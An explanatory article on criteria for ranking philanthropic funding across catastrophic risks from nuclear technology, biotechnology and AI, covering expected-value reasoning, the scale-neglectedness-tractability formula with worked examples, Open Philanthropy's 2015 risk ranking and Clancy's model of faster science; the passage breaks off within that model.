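# Criteria for prioritising funding across catastrophic technological risks

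## What is a funder ranking, and what can the money do?

A funder ranking is an ordered list of problems that a foundation, government agency or private donor uses to decide what to fund first. Rankings of catastrophic technological risk cover a few technologies, chiefly nuclear technology, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI), whose misuse or failure could cause worldwide harm. All are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or equipment can bring great benefit or great harm. Uranium fission, for example, is used in both power stations and bombs. Most inventions do not need this attention. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter for the British government's chief scientific adviser, Beckstead and Ord (2014) observed that the risks of new technologies have historically been small compared with their benefits, but that unprecedented risks may be an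 exception.

Funder rankings usually compare cause areas, which are broad problems that a funder treats as single items when it divides its budget. One cause area is biosecurity, which covers all work to prevent, detect and withstand dangerous outbreaks, especially deliberate or engineered ones. Another is AI safety, which covers technical and policy work to prevent catastrophic misuse of advanced AI (systems able to do most intellectual work at or above the level of skilled people) or loss of control over it. According to *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, choosing the right problem can multiply a person's impact more than a hundredfold. The guide bases that figure on an example from global health, where money goes about twenty times as far among the world's poorest people as among the poor of rich countries,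 and picking the best treatments adds perhaps another factor of five. Researchers could measure those treatments in controlled trials, but they can't run trials on global catastrophes, so the difference in impact between working on one technological risk and another is much harder to establish.

### Origins

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that asteroid impacts, a runaway accident in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism each deserved more effort than they got, and that one cost-benefit method could assess them all. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, recounts that Posner set super-intelligent machines aside because they would need decades of further science. By 2014, *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, a Future of Humanity Institute policy brief by Nick Beckstead, Nick Bostrom,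 Toby Ord and four co-authors, named AI as a possible source of global catastrophe alongside synthetic biology, geoengineering and distributed manufacturing. Large philanthropic funders also took up the question. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, according to GiveWell (2017). The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, received 26 percent of the AI company OpenAI when the company became a public benefit corporation in 2025, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

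### How much harm, and how likely

A global catastrophe kills or gravely harms people on a worldwide scale, as an engineered pandemic might. Writers use different thresholds, so a reader can compare their figures only after checking which threshold each one used. The Future of Humanity Institute group had in mind hundreds of millions or billions of deaths. Posner's cases ranged from the loss of a fifth of world output to the destruction of the Earth. Parson criticised this inconsistency and preferred to set the threshold at the destruction of advanced civilisation.

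An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Permanent loss of control over advanced AI would qualify even if some people survived. 80,000 Hours illustrates the difference between existential and other catastrophes by comparing an imaginary nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second war is about 1 percent worse if we count only people alive today, but vastly worse if we also count all the people who would have lived later.

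Funders also need a way to compare a likely, limited harm with an unlikely, vast one. Economists use expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If an engineered pandemic had one chance in a thousand each year of killing 100 million people, the expected loss would be 100,000 lives a year, even though in almost every year nobody would die. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) applied the same reasoning to a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. He argued that the annual cost of protection should be compared with that annual figure, not with the toll of the whole disaster. By this measure, warning systems and public education are worth their cost. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would cost more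 than it was worth.

The Future of Humanity Institute brief contains a similar calculation for dangerous technology as a whole. World output was then $70 trillion a year. With no further growth, and a discount rate of 3 percent (a dollar next year counts for about 3 percent less than a dollar now), all future output has a present value of $70 trillion ÷ 0.03, which is more than $2,000 trillion. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global risks had put the chance of a technological catastrophe within a century above 10 percent, or roughly 0.1 percent a year. The group then supposed that a catastrophe would wipe out a tenth of the value of civilisation:

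$2,000 trillion × 0.1 × 0.001 = $200 billion a year.

That is the expected loss, so complete protection would be worth at most that much on these assumptions. The weakest assumption is the 10 percent, which was a guess by people who had chosen to attend a conference on the subject.

Changes to such guesses can reverse a conclusion. Posner argued against running a particle collider that had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. He valued the loss from such a disaster at $600 trillion and put its probability at one in 10 million per year of operation, which gives an expected loss of about $500 million over ten years. Including that loss turned the collider's net benefit of $400 million into a net cost of $100 million. Parson repeated the calculation with an upper bound on the probability of one in 500 million per year, from physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. This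 reduced the expected loss to $10 million, so the collider again had a net benefit.

### Why protection goes short of money

Even if the true expected loss were a small fraction of $200 billion a year, it would seem to justify substantial spending. But markets and individual governments have little incentive to pay for protection against a global catastrophe, because it is a public good that benefits everyone, including those who contributed nothing. A country with a twentieth of the world's people that pays for worldwide outbreak detection gets very roughly a twentieth of the benefit, and it would do better if someone else paid. The Future of Humanity Institute group pointed out that, for some threats, one country's refusal to cooperate can cause severe problems for the rest.

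Governments also tend to act after a disaster, and these dangers are new and have not yet caused one. In an ordinary market, a few well-informed speculators can put a price on a risk that everyone else ignores, but states must agree on how bad a risk is before they can cooperate on protection. The costs of regulation fall on a few agencies and industries, which have strong reason to lobby against it, while the benefits are spread thinly across everyone and go unnoticed as long as nothing goes wrong.

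Part of the benefit of reducing these risks goes to people not yet born, who, as 80,000 Hours observes, cannot vote or buy things. A politician who faces an election in two years gains little by spending on them. Coefficient Giving (2025) also points to incentives within the AI and biotechnology industries, where the rewards for a more capable product come quickly and go to the leading companies, while the risks are uncertain, distant and borne by others.

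Market failure gives a donor a reason to fund scientific progress as well as protection, because faster science is also a public good. Coefficient Giving argues that the returns from early-stage research spread too widely for any investor to collect them. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) defend the OpenAI Foundation's grants for open scientific datasets by arguing that no individual institution may have enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. A donor therefore still has to find out whether progress or protection is shorter of money.

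Donors do not automatically fund the causes most short of money. Most choose a cause out of personal passion or experience, according to Coefficient Giving, and philanthropists have no common measure of success comparable to profit. A foundation can make useless grants for as long as its endowment lasts, whereas a company that keeps losing money eventually closes. Explicit criteria are an attempt to supply some of the discipline that losses impose on companies.

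### Three uses of a grant

A donor who has chosen to focus on a dual-use technology can fund work to speed up its development (an acceleration grant), to delay or limit it (a restraint grant), or to make it less dangerous (a safety grant).

| | Nuclear technology | Biotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration grant | Research on new reactor designs | Open datasets for drug discovery | Computing time for university researchers |
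| Restraint grant | Advocacy for a treaty that caps warheads | Advocacy for limits on the riskiest virus research | Research on how states could verify a pause in development |
| Safety grant | Better training for reactor operators | Vaccines that researchers can adapt to new diseases | Independent tests of new models |

In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute proposed both restraints on research and safety measures. It wanted a government body to oversee public funding of research in the highest-risk areas, and gave Dutch work on avian flu as an example of research that needed regulation. Some of its safety measures would make a disaster less likely, such as screening by companies that make DNA to order, or secure virtual environments for testing new AI systems. Others would reduce the harm if a disaster happened, such as broad-spectrum vaccines, early-warning systems and emergency plans.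 The institute also proposed compulsory insurance against catastrophic accidents, which would both make the most dangerous research more expensive and reward laboratories for better safety procedures.

Only governments can impose most of these measures. A private funder pays for the research, advocacy and expert staff that make a good policy more likely, which is slower and less certain than buying a vaccine. Parson went further, arguing that reducing the risk of bioterrorism is not mainly a matter of spending money. The available responses included wider police powers, controls on who may do certain research and limits on civil liberties. Such restrictions burden scientists and citizens, and a funder's accounts don't include that burden.

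The OpenAI Foundation makes both acceleration and safety grants. Its acceleration grants include support for OpenADMET, which Mahajan and Trefethen describe as a set of open datasets and competitions to test whether AI models can predict how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules. For safety, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* lists biosecurity and the independent testing of AI models within a programme on "AI resilience". None of the four programmes in the update (life sciences, jobs, resilience and communities) aims to slow AI down, and funding such work would be awkward for a foundation that owns part of an AI company.

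Acceleration, restraint and safety describe a grant's effects, whatever the donor intended, and a single grant can have more than one of these effects. A broad-spectrum vaccine protects against engineered disease and also brings an ordinary medical benefit sooner. A method that makes an AI model more reliable may also make it easier to sell, which would speed up its spread.

### Ranking dangers and ranking grants

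A donor has to know how much of the potential loss from each technology the next grant would prevent. Ranking technologies this way can produce a quite different order from ranking them by danger, which compares how much there is to lose.

In his book, Posner used a shortcut to skip this step. He divided annual spending against a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause, and treated the result as the annual probability that the spending implied. If the true probability was much higher, society was doing too little. For bioterrorism, he divided $2 billion a year by a loss of $1 quadrillion (100 million American deaths at $7 million each, rounded up for collateral harm), which gives two in a million. Parson, who had no firm data either, guessed that the true figure was between one in 10,000 and one in 100 a year. On that guess, the case for doing more was overwhelming by Posner's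 test.

The trouble is that the test compares total spending with total danger. Suppose that annual spending E lowers the probability P of a fixed loss L according to the formula P = k × E^(−a), where k is a constant and a measures how strongly the probability responds to money. The sum of spending and expected loss is then smallest when

E = a × P × L.

If 1 percent more spending cuts the probability by about 1 percent, then a equals 1, so the best budget equals the remaining expected loss and Posner's shortcut works. If 1 percent more spending cuts the probability by only 0.1 percent, the best budget is a tenth of the remaining expected loss. At the extremes, Parson noted that if no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however terrible the catastrophe. Another risk may be so easy to remove that a sum far below its expected loss is enough.

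The effect of the marginal dollar, the next one given, matters to a donor, and it can differ greatly from the average effect of the dollars already spent. For example, the first team to test AI models for a particular kind of dangerous behaviour may find faults that nobody had looked for, while a twentieth team using the same methods will mostly find the same faults again.

Coefficient Giving's staff first choose causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, which they regard as proxies for cost-effectiveness, then look for the best grants within each cause. Researchers can measure progress on lead poisoning by tracking lead levels in a population. For a cause such as catastrophic bioterrorism, where the aim is to lower a probability that nobody can observe, the staff find formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less useful and rely more on intermediate goals and qualitative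 comparison. A funder can therefore rank a cause first even if nobody can show that any particular grant within it has made a catastrophe less likely.

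## How do scale, neglectedness and tractability produce a ranking?

Coefficient Giving chooses causes by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale, also called importance, is how much good would come from solving the whole problem. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already receives. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Multiplying the three gives the good that one more dollar would do, and a funder can rank causes by the result.

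Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, developed the criteria around 2013 as an informal guide. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, later supplied much of the algebra. His 2014 paper, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived a formula for the expected benefit of a dollar of research that gave tractability a mathematical meaning. 80,000 Hours, which calls tractability "solvability", used to score it qualitatively. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the organisation redefined it as the percentage of a problem that doubling resources would solve.

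### The formula

Written out in full, the product is

good ÷ extra dollar = (good ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional rise in resources) × (proportional rise in resources ÷ extra dollar).

Scale is the good done per share of the problem solved, tractability is the share solved per proportional rise in resources, and neglectedness is the proportional rise in resources per extra dollar. When the three are multiplied, the share solved and the proportional rise in resources cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

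Suppose solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, and the world spends $500 million a year on it. If 1 percent more money would solve another 0.1 percent of the problem, its tractability is 0.1. An extra $1 million raises spending by 0.2 percent, which solves 0.02 percent of the problem and does 0.2 units of good.

The equation holds for any numbers, because it only multiplies and divides by the same quantities. It is useful if a funder can estimate the three factors more easily than their product. Most people have no intuition about how much $1,000 reduces the risk of an engineered pandemic, but they can find out roughly what the world spends on prevention, and they may have a view on what doubling it would achieve.

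### Why neglectedness is one over current spending

If current spending is R dollars, one more dollar raises it by the proportion 1 ÷ R. This proportion is of little use to a funder unless tractability stays about the same as a field grows. If every dollar did equal good, however many came before it, a 1 percent rise in spending would achieve ten times as much in a field ten times the size. The higher tractability would exactly offset the lower neglectedness, and a donor could ignore current spending.

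The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of resources solves the same additional share of the problem. Going from $50 million to $100 million then achieves as much as going from $500 million to $1 billion. In symbols, the share solved is

S = t × ln R + c,

where t and c are constants and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of this curve is t ÷ R, so if the whole problem is worth V,

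good per extra dollar = V × t ÷ R.

If tractability is a constant, t, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to what others already spend. Doubling spending solves t × ln 2, or about 0.69t, of the problem. If t is 0.1, doubling spending solves about 7 percent of the problem.

The same three factors appear in the power law used earlier to test Posner's shortcut, P = k × E^(−a). Under that law, one more dollar lowers the expected loss by a × P × L ÷ E, where the expected loss P × L is the scale, a is the tractability and 1 ÷ E is the neglectedness.

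One reason to expect logarithmic returns is that funders don't know how hard a problem is. Suppose a vaccine might cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion to develop, and a funder thinks the true cost is equally likely to fall within each doubling in that range. The range spans about ten doublings, so each doubling of total spending adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole fields, which contain many problems with very different costs. If researchers solve the cheapest and most valuable ones first, progress per dollar falls in roughly the same way.

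There is some evidence from the history of science that returns to research are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also grown roughly linearly despite exponentially rising resources, though other causes may contribute. Cotton-Barratt shows how to turn such a trend into an estimate. If medical research grows by 3 percent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3 percent increase in resources adds about 0.6 months of healthy life. This method doesn't work for extinction risk, because there is no trend to observe.

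Cotton-Barratt calls the logarithmic rule a first approximation that holds over a reasonable range but breaks down at the very start and very end of a field. Early returns may be higher than the rule predicts and late ones lower. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. With square-root returns, the value of the next dollar falls as 1 ÷ √R, so it is half as much in a field with four times the money, compared with a quarter under the logarithmic rule. A funder who applies the logarithmic rule to young fields may therefore overstate the advantage of funding the smallest ones.

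Measured neglectedness also depends on which resources are counted. The logarithmic argument concerns everything invested so far, but funders usually compare one year's spending. Two fields might each spend $100 million this year. A field that has always grown by 50 percent a year would have spent about $300 million to date, while one that has always grown by 5 percent a year would have spent about $2.1 billion. Annual figures make them look equally neglected, although the faster-growing field has received only a seventh as much.

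### A worked example

Let problem A be the one above, worth 1,000 units and receiving $500 million a year. Problem B is worth 300 units and receives $50 million. Both have a tractability of 0.1. The good done by an extra $1 million is

A: 1,000 × 0.1 ÷ 500 = 0.2 units

B: 300 × 0.1 ÷ 50 = 0.6 units.

B scores three times as high as A, even though A is more than three times as large. This advantage shrinks as donors give more to B. At $100 million a year B offers 0.3 units, and at $150 million it offers 0.2, the same as A.

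The three-to-one ratio applies only to the next small grant. Giving B the whole $100 million needed to reach the tie would do about 33 units of good, which is less than twice the roughly 18 units from giving the same sum to A.

B's lead also depends on assuming equal tractability. If A's tractability were 0.3, the two would tie from the start. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* describes tractability as typically the hardest of the three factors to score, because it requires a forecast, whereas existing spending can be measured.

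### Open Philanthropy's ranking of catastrophic risks

Large funders have mostly used the criteria without multiplying them together. Berger (2014), in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, applied them to dangers that could worsen humanity's very long-term course, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction. He judged these risks important and neglected but not very tractable, since humanity has little experience of them and a philanthropist would struggle to know whether a grant had helped.

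Berger gave natural disasters a lower priority because humans have survived them for so long. If natural disasters had a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction every 10,000 years, humans would have had only about a 4 percent chance of lasting 300,000 years. An asteroid impact large enough to possibly cause a global catastrophe happens about once every 700,000 years, and NASA had already tracked 93 percent of the near-Earth asteroids of that size and found none on course to hit Earth. Berger put the remaining risk at about one in 100,000 over a century. Large volcanic eruptions were more likely, but nobody could prevent them and scientists could do little to predict them.

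That left human-made dangers. Nuclear weapons could do as much harm as the leading candidates, but Berger thought the field was more crowded, with philanthropic funding in the tens of millions of dollars a year. He personally ranked biosecurity first, then geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), then AI. He was unsure about AI because most academic researchers did not then regard powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk. Karnofsky disagreed in a note within the same post. He accepted that expert opinion gave some reason to think little useful preparation was possible, but thought the stakes were large enough to justify the work even if it was unlikely to succeed. In terms of the formula, he thought scale could make up for low tractability.

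In early 2015, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published a fuller ranking. For each risk, staff described the most damaging scenario and a less extreme one, and gave each a rough likelihood over the next century. They also graded the overall level of risk, the remaining philanthropic opportunities and the need for a full-time specialist. The table shows their grades for ten of the risks, with 1 as the highest priority.

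| Cause | Priority | Level of risk | Opportunities for a philanthropist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Relatively strong |
| Geoengineering research and governance | 2 | Medium-high | Possibly very strong |
| Geomagnetic storms | 2 | Medium-low | Relatively strong |
| Artificial intelligence | 2 | High | Highly uncertain |
| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | Not many left |
| Other climate change work | 4 | Medium-high | Not many left |
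| Large volcanic eruptions | 4 | Low | Not many left |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | 4 | Medium | Few known |
| Near-Earth asteroids | 5 | Low | Moderate |
| Antibiotic resistance | 5 | Low | Relatively strong |

Open Philanthropy ranked geomagnetic storms, disturbances from the sun that can damage power grids, above nuclear weapons despite the lower risk, because it saw more useful work on storms still without funding. It first wanted to know, however, how much damage a severe storm could do. It gave a risk low priority if massive global disruption was highly unlikely within a century, or if it had found fewer useful projects that others were not already doing. Antibiotic resistance ranked at the bottom for the first reason, since civilisation had managed without antibiotics until about 1940.

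Open Philanthropy put biosecurity first partly because it seemed the best of the high-ranking causes for a full-time hire, a practical consideration that the formula doesn't include. Biosecurity suited a full-time hire because the field was large and complicated, with many possible partners and substantial government spending that a philanthropist might influence. Staff also considered it the most threatening risk on the list, with the possible exception of AI.

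Open Philanthropy had difficulty judging how neglected AI risks were because Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to research on them, and staff did not know what gaps would remain. Berger had known of no philanthropic funding above single-digit millions a year for any catastrophic risk outside nuclear security and climate change. If a field grew from $5 million to $15 million, the next dollar would be worth a third as much under the logarithmic rule. A single donor can therefore change a small field's ranking within a year, which is one reason not to rely on old rankings.

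### Turning judgements into scores

80,000 Hours scores problems numerically, whereas Open Philanthropy described its criteria in words. The 80,000 Hours scales are logarithmic, with two points representing a tenfold difference, so a funder can add scores instead of multiplying quantities. A problem that receives $1 billion a year scores 4 for neglectedness, one that receives $100 million scores 6, and one that receives $10 million scores 8. A problem scores 4 for solvability if doubling the direct effort would solve 1 percent of it, and 6 if doubling it would solve 10 percent.

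On these scales, problem B scores 2 points higher than problem A on neglectedness and about 1 point lower on scale, so it leads by roughly 1 point overall, a threefold difference. 80,000 Hours treats any gap of 3 points or less as a close call, and has reasonable confidence only when the gap reaches 4 points, a hundredfold difference.

This caution is reasonable, because errors multiply along with the factors. If a funder knows scale, neglectedness and tractability each only to within a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about seven. The ratio between two problems is then uncertain by a factor of about 15. Some of 80,000 Hours' scores imply that work on one problem does 10,000 times as much good as work on another, but the organisation does not believe the true differences are that large.

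Scale is difficult to score for a different reason, because it requires a common unit for very different benefits. 80,000 Hours gives the same 14 points to a 1 percent reduction in the risk of extinction, a $100 trillion rise in yearly world output and a billion years of healthy life saved each year. It calls these exchange rates extremely uncertain and says its yardsticks are not fully up to date. A funder who thought extinction risk mattered ten times less would take 2 points off every problem scored on extinction risk, enough to reverse many rankings. Much of the disagreement is over how to count future generations.

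80,000 Hours now ranks risks from advanced AI first among the world's problems. It began in 2009 with global health, then took up factory farming and existential risks. In 2016 it wrote that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of a lifetime. It bases its ranking partly on evidence outside its scores for scale, neglectedness and tractability.

### Asking experts what $10 million would achieve

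A survey can replace one person's scores with those of many specialists. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated their agreement that solving an area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. That threshold is far below a global catastrophe. They also rated tractability, defined as whether about $10 million of additional investment over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

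The survey multiplied the average ratings for importance and tractability and left out neglectedness. This was consistent because it asked about tractability in terms of a fixed sum rather than a proportional rise in funding. If $10 million achieves more in a small field, a respondent who knows the field can allow for that in the tractability rating, so a separate bonus for low spending would have counted the same effect twice.

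The study of how new abilities emerge as AI models grow had the highest product of importance and tractability scores, 21.25 out of 25, though only three people had rated its importance and four its tractability. Tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came next. Access control and interface hardening, which protects AI systems from intruders, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such security work needs larger programmes over several years, so a funder with $100 million might reasonably rank it much higher than one with $10 million.

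These products are less precise than they look, because a rating of 4 out of 5 does not mean twice as much agreement as a rating of 2, and a 1-to-5 scale cannot show that one area is a hundred times as important as another. The published list of 15 leading areas was supposed to include only those averaging at least 4 on both ratings, but two fell short on tractability. Respondents also rated areas in which they had expertise, and because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people had favoured their own work.

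*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts to produce separate rankings for importance and cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance. A public collection of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness, presumably because it would be cheap to build, followed by specifications for the most demanding security tests of AI systems. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests. RAND, the research institute that employs other authors, asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The experts chose the order, but Irregular's staff helped design the process.

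### Causes are broader than grants

Donors fund particular projects, but a cause's score describes the typical opportunity within it. Among the health treatments that 80,000 Hours discusses, the best initially appeared to do about 10 times as much good per dollar as the average and 60 times as much as the median, although later corrections lowered the top result. If projects against catastrophic risk vary to a similar degree, the best project on one problem would do much more good per dollar than an ordinary project on another.

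Whoever ranks causes also chooses how broadly to define them. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one, as malaria does against global health, and that a motivated person could exploit this. To prevent this, it recommends measuring scale and neglectedness for the same problem. If someone divides B into ten equal parts, each worth 30 units and receiving $5 million, each part offers the same return as B because its scale and funding have shrunk in proportion.

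The remedy fails for a part that receives no funding, because 1 ÷ R is then infinite. The logarithmic rule was never meant to apply at zero spending. 80,000 Hours avoids dividing by zero by assuming that any problem receives at least $1 million unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise.

Defenders of cause rankings reply that nobody can examine every possible grant. *Doing Prioritization Better*, a 2025 essay about effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), points out that researchers who start from individual projects may compare every tropical disease they can think of and never consider AI. It also warns that a cause can look hugely important but lack experienced organisations and projects ready for money. It estimates that ten organisations in the movement devote 89 percent of their prioritisation staff to comparing options within a cause,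 9 percent to comparing causes and only 2 percent to comparing individual projects across causes, which is the comparison that would show whether A's best grant beats B's.

### Little money may mean few good projects

A problem may receive little funding because other funders examined it and had good reason to leave. 80,000 Hours notes that research on the causes of ageing receives little money relative to the harm ageing does, but many scientists also believe the problem is very hard. A donor who looks only at spending could mistake an intractable problem for an opportunity.

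The formula can account for this through a lower tractability score, provided that somebody investigates why the problem is neglected. 80,000 Hours accepts that low spending is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, and recommends asking why markets, governments and other donors have not solved it. One such reason for catastrophic risks is that reducing them is a public good. Another is a difference in values. Someone who cares far more about future people than most donors do should expect to find good opportunities that those donors have passed over. Later donors can learn from even a disappointing first grant whether the problem is worth pursuing.

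An extremely neglected field may also have too few people to make good use of $20 million next year. In 2015, Open Philanthropy found few researchers or organisations working on geoengineering, and thought that a specialist might have to persuade people to enter the field before there was much to fund. It was unsure whether persuading them would be wise or efficient.

### Returns can rise before they fall

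The formula gives a misleading answer when a project needs a minimum sum. If a vaccine trial costs $50 million and a funder has $10 million, the money may achieve nothing unless others contribute. If others have already raised $40 million, the same $10 million completes the trial. Here the better-funded project offers the higher return, but ranking by 1 ÷ R places it lower.

80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas, and that rising returns are more likely inside organisations. Some thresholds also matter less when funders don't know where they lie. A funder who has no idea whether success will cost $5 million or $500 million can still treat each doubling of spending as adding a similar chance of success. But where the cost of a trial or laboratory is already known, the funder should compare the whole project's benefit with its total cost instead of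 relying on the value of one more dollar.

### Counting the same thing twice

*Review of ITN Critiques* (DirectedEvolution, 2019) lists double-counting among the practical problems with the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) method. The mistake is easy to make because many people understand tractability as how much progress a given sum would buy, which already reflects how crowded a field is. If they then award extra points for neglectedness, they count low spending twice.

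The error can be large. In the worked example, the share of the problem solved per dollar is 0.1 ÷ R. Multiplying by 1 ÷ R again gives 1,000 ÷ 500² for A and 300 ÷ 50² for B, ignoring a constant common to both. B's lead grows from a factor of 3 to a factor of 30, with no new information about either problem.

Indirect work, which helps with a problem without aiming to, can also be counted twice. Most progress against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research, according to 80,000 Hours. It counts only direct spending under neglectedness and lowers solvability where indirect work has already used up the promising approaches. If B also received $450 million of equally useful indirect work, doubling its direct budget of $50 million would increase the total effort by only a tenth. A scorer who added the $450 million to current spending and also lowered solvability because of it would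 penalise B twice.

*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* argues that many of the objections apply to the informal version of the method and not to the formula. This is a fair answer on double-counting, which the exact definitions rule out, but a weaker one to the objection about rising returns. When returns rise, the equation remains true, but tractability changes with every grant and low spending no longer indicates a good opportunity.

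### Estimating cost-effectiveness directly

A funder that can estimate all three factors can calculate the good done by an extra dollar, so critics ask why it shouldn't estimate that figure directly. Suppose a $2 million grant would lower the chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people by one in a million. The grant would save 100 lives in expectation, at $20,000 each. This calculation doesn't require the total harm from all pandemics or the amount the world spends on preventing them, and it doesn't assume diminishing returns.

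80,000 Hours agrees that direct estimates are sensible when good data and a common measure of success exist. It developed the three-factor method for cases that lack these, such as political advocacy, original research and fields whose interventions nobody has studied properly. The one-in-a-million figure in the example would have to come from somebody's judgement.

Direct estimates also depend on what other funders would do. Cotton-Barratt points out that research nobody does now will probably be done later, so the benefit of paying for it today is often that the result arrives sooner. If another donor would have funded the $2 million project a year later, most of the 100 lives may not be due to the grant.

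## How should a technology's benefits count when its dangers are ranked?

The calculations so far include the harm that a grant prevents but not the good that the technology does. Ranking technologies by their benefits minus their harms, with the worst balance first, is correct for some grants and a mistake for others, depending on what the money changes.

Suppose a technology brings benefits of 100 units a year and has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does 50,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 50 units a year, so the technology's net benefit is 50 units a year. An acceleration grant that brings it a year sooner gains 50 units, and a restraint grant that delays it by a year loses 50. A safety grant that halves the chance of catastrophe for ten years prevents 25 units of expected harm a year, or 250 in total.

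If the benefits were only 10 units a year, the technology would do 40 units more harm than good each year. Speeding it up would then be harmful and delaying it would be useful, but the safety grant would still be worth 250.

| Grant | Benefits of 100 a year | Benefits of 10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration: one year sooner | +50 | −40 |
| Restraint: one year later | −50 | +40 |
| Safety: half the risk for ten years | +250 | +250 |

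The safety grant has the same value in both columns because the technology's benefits occur with or without it. A funder who paid for safety only where a technology did more harm than good would forgo the 250 units in the first column.

Each grant also changes the value of the others. Once the safety grant cuts the expected harm to 25 a year, bringing the more beneficial technology forward by a year is worth 75 instead of 50. Delaying the less beneficial one still helps, but less than before, because it now does 15 units more harm than good each year.

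### When benefits change the value of safety work

The safety grant keeps its full value of 250 units only if it doesn't reduce the technology's benefits. If the tests it funds reduced benefits of 100 units a year by a tenth for ten years, 100 units would be lost and the grant would be worth 150. For a technology with benefits of 1,000 units a year, the same tests would lose 1,000 units, four times the grant's full value. Very large benefits are therefore a reason to look for safety measures that don't slow a technology down.

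A disaster can also end a technology's benefits, and human extinction would end the benefits of every technology. If the catastrophe in the example led governments to ban the technology for 20 years, the lost benefits would add 2,000 units to the 50,000 already lost. That raises the value of the safety grant by only 4 percent, to 260. But if an accident did 500 units of direct damage and led to the same ban, the total loss would be 2,500 units, four-fifths of it in lost benefits. In such cases, people who want the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power have a strong reason of their own to fund safety.

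One technology may also make another more or less dangerous. Suppose AI helped researchers design vaccines so quickly that the yearly chance of a 50,000-unit pandemic fell from 0.1 percent to 0.08 percent. That would add 10 units a year to the benefits of AI. If AI instead helped attackers more than defenders and the chance rose to 0.12 percent, 10 units a year would count against it.

In these examples a funder can choose between more benefit and less danger. Sometimes the benefit and the danger come from the same activity, and the only choice is how much of it to have. Matt Clancy and Charles Jones have each modelled such a choice.

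### Clancy's model of faster science

Biology research produces medicines, but it may also enable small groups to engineer deadly viruses. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asked whether a philanthropist should speed up science given this possible danger. He was a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, which had to make such decisions. In his model, science eventually crosses a threshold that begins a "time of perils", when everyone faces an extra yearly probability d of dying in an engineered pandemic. One more year of science today brings that period forward by a year.

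Clancy introduces the model with a parent who could pause science for a year. The child will be born just as the time of perils begins, and without the pause will live through one more dangerous year. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born. If each life has a value of U, the expected cost of the year of science is 2dU. The benefits come later, to the grandchild, whose life improves by a proportion x through higher income and y through better health. The parent should be indifferent when 2dU = (x + y)U, which gives a break-even risk of

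d* = (x + y) ÷ 2.

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25 percent. He assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income and that a year of healthy life is worth 2 units on that scale, so x is 0.0025 ÷ 2, or about 0.13 percent. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.34 years annually. Clancy attributes 56 percent of that rise to science, which makes y about 0.26 percent. The break-even risk is then about 0.2 percent a year.

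The full model adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive in each future year t:

V = Σ pᵗ × n(t) × u(t), where u(t) = 2 + ln(income in year t ÷ income today).

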